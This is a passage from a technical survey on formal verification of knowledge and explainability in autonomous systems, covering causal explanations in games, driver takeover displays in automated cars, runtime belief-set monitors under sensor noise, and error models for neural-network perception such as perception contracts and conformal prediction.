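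In the worst case, the algorithm's complexity is a tower of exponentials that grows with nesting, as it is for perfect-recall knowledge alone. For the three requirements, it is polynomial in the size of the system and exponential in the size of the effect formula. The algorithm does not construct the cause, so a successful check does not provide the text for a dashboard message. The 2024 paper's tool, CORP, computes causes as automata. Carelli and colleagues prove that the size of such an automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the effect.

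### Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

In the rock-paper-scissors model, players see only whether they lost or drew, not each other's moves. The ordinary game still meets all three requirements, because a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won.

A popular variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock cannot tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well. Scissors would have beaten paper, and paper would have beaten the well, so the game fails the internal and full requirements. It still meets the external one because the player knows which of the opponent's moves would have avoided the loss. The fourth move also improves privacy. In the ordinary game, a player who loses with scissors knows that the opponent chose rock, but in the variant the opponent could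 have chosen the well. The explainability checks took about half a second for the ordinary game and about a second for the variant.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested how the method scales on a cooperative version of matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and everybody wins if all the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the result. With more than two players, this game fails all three requirements. If each player also learns when theirs was the only coin that didn't match, the game meets the internal requirement for any number of players. The largest test had 12 players and 4,096 transitions, and the explainability checks' running time grew polynomially with the size of the system.

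The extra signal has a drawback that adding players cannot remove, because anyone who learns that theirs was the only odd coin also learns everybody else's choice.

All these benchmarks are discrete games or auctions, with no sensors, motion or other physical dynamics. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) is closer to physical systems because it computes causes in networks of timed automata, but it explains individual violations and does not check what an agent knows.

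For a physical system, the engineer would first need a finite model. If that model over-approximates the system by allowing extra executions, the check can succeed on the model even though the real system fails. Suppose a simplified model of the blind auction allows any bidder to win, whatever anyone does. Every loss then has an empty cause and all the bidders know this, so the model meets the internal requirement, but the real auction does not. Unlike a successful check of "the car passes only if it knows the lane is clear", a successful check of this requirement does not carry over to the real system, because the extra executions change the causes themselves.

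### Other definitions of an explanation

Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, argue that no definition of explainability is right for every context. Their logic, YLTL, uses statements of the form "if $\alpha$ had been true, $\psi$ might have been true" instead of causes. In their example, a recruiter chooses a preferred job type and gender in each round, and an applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version, the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards. They define four requirements for rounds without an offer:

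| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Internal | the applicant knows a particular pair of their own attributes that could have led to an offer |
| Weak | the applicant knows that some such pair exists, but perhaps not which |
| General | like internal, but the pair may include the recruiter's preferences |
| External | the *recruiter* knows a pair of the applicant's attributes that could have led to an offer |

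"External" has a different meaning here than in YLTL². General explainability is useful when applicants cannot change the outcome themselves. For example, if the recruiter wants an accountant and the applicant cannot qualify as one, no change to the application would help, but the applicant can still learn that a different recruiter preference would have helped.

The published formula for the weak requirement does not express its intended meaning. It combines all the pairs into one condition, "if the applicant had had some pair of attributes". The applicant always has some pair, so the most similar execution is the actual one, in which there was no offer. The formula is therefore false after every rejection, even when the internal requirement holds. Using a separate "if" statement for each pair, and joining these statements with "or" inside the knowledge operator, would fix this.

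YLTL also lets each agent have its own measure of similarity. An engineer can hold gender fixed in the applicant's comparisons, so that only changes the applicant could reasonably make count as explanations, and still let gender vary in the recruiter's comparisons. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that checking YLTL is decidable but report no tool. In YLTL, the engineer has to list the possible explanations in the formula, whereas YLTL² covers every possible cause.

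Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, study two simpler kinds of explanation for a given execution. A sufficient reason is a set of events that guarantees the outcome, and a contrastive explanation is a similar execution with a different outcome. For the car that passes if either source reports "clear", the camera's report and the message are each a minimal sufficient reason, and a contrastive explanation is an execution in which both are different. Verifying such explanations is PSPACE-complete. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe have a prototype, but their definitions do not include what anyone knows.

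### A takeover request

In some automated cars, the driver may stop monitoring the road but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Takeover time measures behaviour, and a driver may respond quickly without knowing what is wrong.

The following specification is only an illustration. Suppose a car requests a takeover one step after its camera is blocked, its radar fails or roadworks appear ahead, and let $A$ contain these three events. The model treats them as actions of the car's surroundings and components. A designer might require

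$$\Box\big(request \rightarrow X^5\, \exists C\; K_{driver}(C \overset{A}{\leadsto} Y^5 request)\big)$$

where $X^5$ means "five steps later" and $Y^5$ means "five steps earlier". Five steps after any request, the driver must know what caused it. The logic assumes perfect recall, so learning the cause sooner also counts.

- A display that shows only "take over" fails, because the driver cannot distinguish a blocked camera from a failed radar.
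- A display that names one problem fails if two can occur together. When the camera is blocked and the radar works, the cause is the camera. When both have failed, either would have been enough, so the cause is "camera or radar". A driver who sees only "camera blocked" cannot tell which of these is the cause.
- A display that lists all the current problems passes.

The internal requirement would be the wrong choice here because a car that never explains anything would satisfy it. Nothing the driver does affects the request, so the cause, defined over the driver's actions, is the set of all action sequences. The driver knows this as soon as the alarm sounds.

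Even the external version assumes that drivers know the model, remember everything they have observed, and draw every conclusion that follows. A lamp that flashes 17 times for a blocked camera and 18 times for a failed radar would therefore pass the check. Drivers are often less aware of the situation after a period of automated driving, according to *When Context Dominates* (2026). An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) stressed that cars must communicate takeovers clearly and allow for human attention and reaction times. Tests with drivers are needed to find out whether they understand a display in time, even if a model checker has shown that it contains enough information.

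### Unacceptable causes and private ones

A decision can be explainable and still be wrong. If an applicant learns that the recruiter rejected them because of their gender, the system has met the general requirement. If a car's owner accepts only the camera as grounds for passing and the car acts on a radio message instead, an investigator can learn that the message caused it to pass, but the car has still broken the rule.

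A verifier can check that rule by requiring that any two executions with the same camera readings lead to the same decisions, even if their messages differ. This requirement is a hyperproperty with two universal quantifiers and no knowledge operator.

Explanations can also reveal private information about other people. In an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, an employer tells a rejected applicant that their pay demand was above a threshold. If the applicant then sees the employer accept a very similar application, they can infer something about the other person's salary. *Beyond Verification* (2025), on auditing privacy leaks, points out that this risk does not arise if an explanation can rely entirely on attributes the observer can already see.

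Sometimes a system cannot let people learn why something happened without revealing information that must stay secret. In a deterministic system, the actual execution always belongs to the cause of its own effects, so anyone who knows the cause also knows that it occurred. Suppose a car pulls over only when a sensor detects that the driver is ill. Passengers who know why it pulled over then know about the illness, so no display can let them learn the cause and also keep the illness secret.

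## Monitoring knowledge and assumptions during operation

A proof may show that a car always knows the lane is clear before it passes, but the proof holds only while the real sensors, roads and other vehicles behave as the model allows. The corridor robot, for example, can halt outside its goal after a single sensor error larger than the model allows. A monitor that runs alongside the system can detect some of these failures as they happen.

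Design-time verdicts can also be too pessimistic. Bollig points out that a model may include behaviour that is impossible in reality, or choices that will only be made during operation. A model checker may then reject a car for lacking knowledge in some rare situation, whereas a monitor only has to check the current trip.

### Building a knowledge monitor

Suppose the parked vehicle is a van that may be pulling out. At each step its edge either stays still or moves one unit further into the lane. Positions are whole numbers, the car's sensor is wrong by at most 1, and the edge starts between 5 and 8, inclusive. As before, the car has room to pass if the edge is below 6.875, which here means 6 or less.

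The monitor stores the van's possible positions as a belief set. After each new reading it does three things:

1. It adds the positions the van could have moved to since the last reading.
2. It removes every position more than 1 away from the new reading.
3. It answers "true" if the lane is clear at all the remaining positions, "false" if the lane is blocked at all of them, and "not yet known" otherwise.

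| Reading | Possible before the reading | Possible after it | Is the lane clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | not yet known |
| 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | true |
| 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | not yet known |
| 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8 | false |

The answer "true" is valid for only one step because the van may move. Bollig's monitors instead check whether the whole run satisfies a temporal property, and their "true" and "false" verdicts are permanent. For the property "the van never blocks the lane", the monitor outputs "not yet known" for the first three steps of this run and "false" from then on.

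Without a model that restricts the future, a monitor can never reach a verdict on some properties. For example, no finite record can settle whether a clear lane always eventually leads to passing, because the car might still pass later, and even if it does, it might ignore the next clear lane. If the property includes a deadline for passing, the monitor can return "false" when the car misses it.

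Suppose the next reading is 4. The van's edge should be at 7, 8 or 9, but the reading allows only 3, 4 or 5, so the belief set is empty. Either the sensor error exceeded 1 or the van reversed, and the model allows neither. "The lane is clear" and "the lane is blocked" both hold at every member of an empty set. Bollig's construction tests for "true" first, so a literal implementation would report a clear lane when the model has failed. His proofs remain correct because they cover only observations the model can produce, but a real monitor needs a fourth answer, "model violated", for this case.

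The monitor can miss smaller violations. If the van's edge is at 7 in the third step and the sensor reads 5, the belief set shrinks to 6 and the monitor wrongly returns "true".

### How noise and timing errors enlarge the set

With real-valued readings, a monitor can store ranges instead of lists. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data do not explicitly account for measurement uncertainty and may therefore give verdicts "with false confidence". One language that does account for it is RLola, which Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, use to separate two kinds of error:

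$$m_t = x_t + \delta d + \varepsilon e_t, \qquad d,\, e_t \in [-1, 1]$$

Here $m_t$ is the reading and $x_t$ is the true value. The offset $\delta d$ is unknown but constant, as with a badly calibrated sensor, while $\varepsilon e_t$ is a new error in each reading.

In the main example, a warehouse robot works out its position by adding up measured distances. Each measurement has the same constant offset, at most $\delta = 0.9$, and a separate error of at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the robot makes ten measured moves forward and ten back, the offset cancels out, and the twenty remaining errors put the final position within 2 units of the calculated one. Simple interval arithmetic gives a margin of 20 units because it stores only an upper and a lower limit, which loses the information that the offset was the same each time. RLola keeps the offset in the calculation without storing every past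 reading by merging errors that always affect the results in the same proportions. This works for a large class of specifications.

The robot must stay between positions 1 and 5. RLola raises an alarm when more than a chosen share of the robot's possible range lies beyond a limit, and the example uses 65%. If the robot could be anywhere from 4 to 6, half the range is beyond 5, so there is no alarm. To monitor knowledge, a verifier should set the share to 0% or 100%. At 0%, the absence of an alarm means that the robot knows it is within the limit, and at 100%, an alarm means that it knows it is outside. Neither conclusion follows at the shares in between, and a share can be read as the probability that the robot is outside only if all positions in the range are equally likely.

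After a trip, an investigator can improve on the online monitor's analysis by searching for a single set of errors that explains all the readings without a violation. In one run of the warehouse robot, an early reading is consistent with the robot being in the safe area only if the offset is positive, and a later one only if it is negative. The online monitor accepts each reading separately, but a solver proves that the robot left the area. However, the solver is slow. It had not finished after an hour on a recorded emissions test drive with about 5,500 events, whereas the online monitor's running time grows only linearly with the length of the record. The car often travelled at close to 140 km/h on that drive. A valid test may exceed 145 km/h for at most 3% of highway driving time, so even small errors from noise could make the monitor reject a valid trip.

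Timing errors also enlarge the set. If the reading that put the van's edge at 6 may be one step old, the edge could now be at 6 or 7, and the monitor's verdict changes from "true" to "not yet known". Similarly, a monitor cannot tell whether a warning met a five-second limit if it appeared 4.9 seconds after a fault by clocks that may disagree by 0.2 seconds. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) adapts a monitoring algorithm to events whose times are known only to a given precision. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) also covers fluctuating message delays, and suggests combining such methods with those for inexact measurements.

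### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

When AJPF checks an agent program, it can try every combination of incoming beliefs. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise-control program that receives four beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations. If the verifier assumes that nobody presses both pedals at once, only 12 need checking. But if pressing both pedals crashes the program, the check will miss the fault, and the program will fail when a driver does so on the road.

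Ferrando and colleagues' remedy is to compile one set of assumptions into both the environment for model checking and a monitor for operation. The assumptions state which beliefs can occur together, in what order, and after which actions. The monitor receives every new belief, withdrawn belief and action, and reports an error when the assumptions do not allow the latest one. For assumptions of this kind, the monitor's work per event does not grow as the trip gets longer. The researchers applied the approach to cruise control and to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

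Much can depend on the monitor. For example, one sample assumption is that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The program has a rule for refusing unsafe acceleration, but under this assumption the model checker never tests that rule. If the monitor reports a violation, the program may still behave correctly, but the proof no longer covers the situation. Engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the check during testing, but after deployment a person or a fail-safe system has to take over.

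The monitor compares beliefs and actions with each other, not with actual road conditions. If the perception software mistakes a van for empty road, the belief "safe" still arrives as usual and violates no assumption.

### Error models for learned perception

For a conventional sensor, an engineer can often specify a maximum error and work out which true values fit a reading. A neural network that estimates distances from camera images comes with no such specification, so the engineer needs a model of the network's errors before determining what the car knows from its output.

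| Error model | What it guarantees | What it assumes about operating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | the true state is always among those the contract allows | the contract holds in all the weather and lighting the car meets |
| Conformal prediction | the true state is in the predicted set with a chosen probability | new data come from the same conditions as the calibration data |
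| Statistical epistemic logic | a property holds for every dataset within a stated distance of the test data | operating data stay within that distance |

#### Perception contracts

A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ the set $M(x)$ of outputs the network might produce. A monitor needs the reverse, the states that could have produced an output $y$:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

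The car knows a fact if it is true in all these states. For example, if the network's estimate is always between 80% and 110% of the true distance, an estimate of 22 metres means that the car ahead is between 20 and 27.5 metres away.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) make the controller act on the riskiest state in this set, which is 20 metres in the example. They prove that the car stays safe if the contract always holds, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with two neural networks for perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. On average, the corrected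 runs took 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

The contract failed in the remaining 12 runs. Miao and colleagues had estimated the set of possible states from about 5,000 recorded examples, and the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. The theorem requires every image to satisfy the contract. If failures were independent, ten images in a row would all satisfy it only about 40% of the time, although consecutive images are not independent.

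#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction allows some errors to exceed a bound but limits how often this happens. An engineer measures the network's error on $N$ calibration examples, sorts the errors, and uses the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error. A new error stays within the bound with at least 95% probability if the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee therefore does not apply in fog if the network was calibrated in sunshine. The 95% is also an average over situations, so if white vans are rare, the bound might fail every time one appears.

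A trip contains many images, and the error bounds must hold for all of them. To be 95% sure that they hold for 100 steps, a simple method requires 99.95% at each step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration trips and produces very wide bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains narrower bounds by dividing the state space into regions with separate error bounds, since a camera may blur at high speed and a laser scanner may suffer from reflections at certain angles. The method combines these bounds with reachability analysis before deployment. In tests on a standard control problem with camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. The guarantee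 still assumes that future trips start and unfold under the same conditions as the recorded ones. A monitor also could not apply the regional bounds directly, because it does not know which region the car is in, so it would have to invert them, as with a perception contract.

During operation, a *shield* can use conformal prediction to block actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that takes a set of possible states predicted by a neural network and allows an action only if it is safe enough in all of them. This resembles the rule that a car may pass only if it knows the lane is clear, except that the set contains the true state only with a chosen probability. The test used a simulated wheeled robot, with 15 possible states, in place of an aircraft following a taxiway's centre line. Raising the required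 confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but made the predicted sets larger, so the robot more often had no permitted action. Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, the robot completed its run more often at 95% but less often at the two higher levels.

Scarbro and colleagues have not proved the safety guarantee they want for each action, because the shield changes where the robot goes. The images the robot sees during operation then come from a different mix of situations than the calibration images. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

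#### Knowledge about datasets

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses whole datasets as possible worlds. The formula $K_a\,\mathbb{P}_{(0.95,1]}\,correct$ means that the classifier is right more than 95% of the time on every dataset that agent $a$ cannot distinguish from the actual one. The logic builds on *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (2019), which can define datasets as indistinguishable when the statistical distance between them is within a set limit.

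Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 97% of its test images. Total variation measures how much the operating data differ from the test data, as the largest difference between the probabilities the two datasets give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.01, accuracy in operation is at least 96% and the formula holds. If the distance can reach 0.05, accuracy could fall to 92% and the formula fails. The assumption about operating conditions becomes an explicit part of the specification.

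Whoever tests the detector has this knowledge. A car cannot use it to determine whether a pedestrian is ahead, so this knowledge cannot replace the set of possible states in a monitor. Kawamoto's framework also excludes temporal and system-level properties and provides no model-checking algorithm.

### When required knowledge is missing

A car that does not know that the lane is clear can wait, but it must decide while it can still stop. At 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 10 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to return a result, the car must take its last useful reading at least 15 metres from the obstacle. If the car still does not know that the lane is clear after that reading, it must treat the lane as blocked.

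Another reading helps only if it can shrink the set of possible states. If the sensor's error is a fixed offset, the car needs a second sensor. Bollig calls a record of observations "ugly" if no continuation can ever produce a verdict. An engineer can identify such cases in advance and program the system to use its fallback at once.

A "model violated" result needs a different response, because further readings would update a model that is already wrong. The system should discard the belief set and switch to a fallback that does not depend on the broken assumption. For a robot with no permitted action, Scarbro and colleagues mention halting, alerting an operator and returning to manual control. They also suggest measuring before deployment how often this happens, since a system that constantly uses its fallback should be redesigned.

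To keep a drone's visit to a depot secret, the monitor has to check each planned movement in advance and block any that would let an onlooker rule out every other explanation for what they observed. An alarm after the leak comes too late to protect the secret, because an onlooker with perfect recall never forgets what they have learned.

When a person, rather than the machine, is required to know something, stopping the machine may not be possible and, as Air France 447 showed, handing over control is not enough. A monitor that hands over control should also display which fact it could not establish and which sensor or assumption failed.
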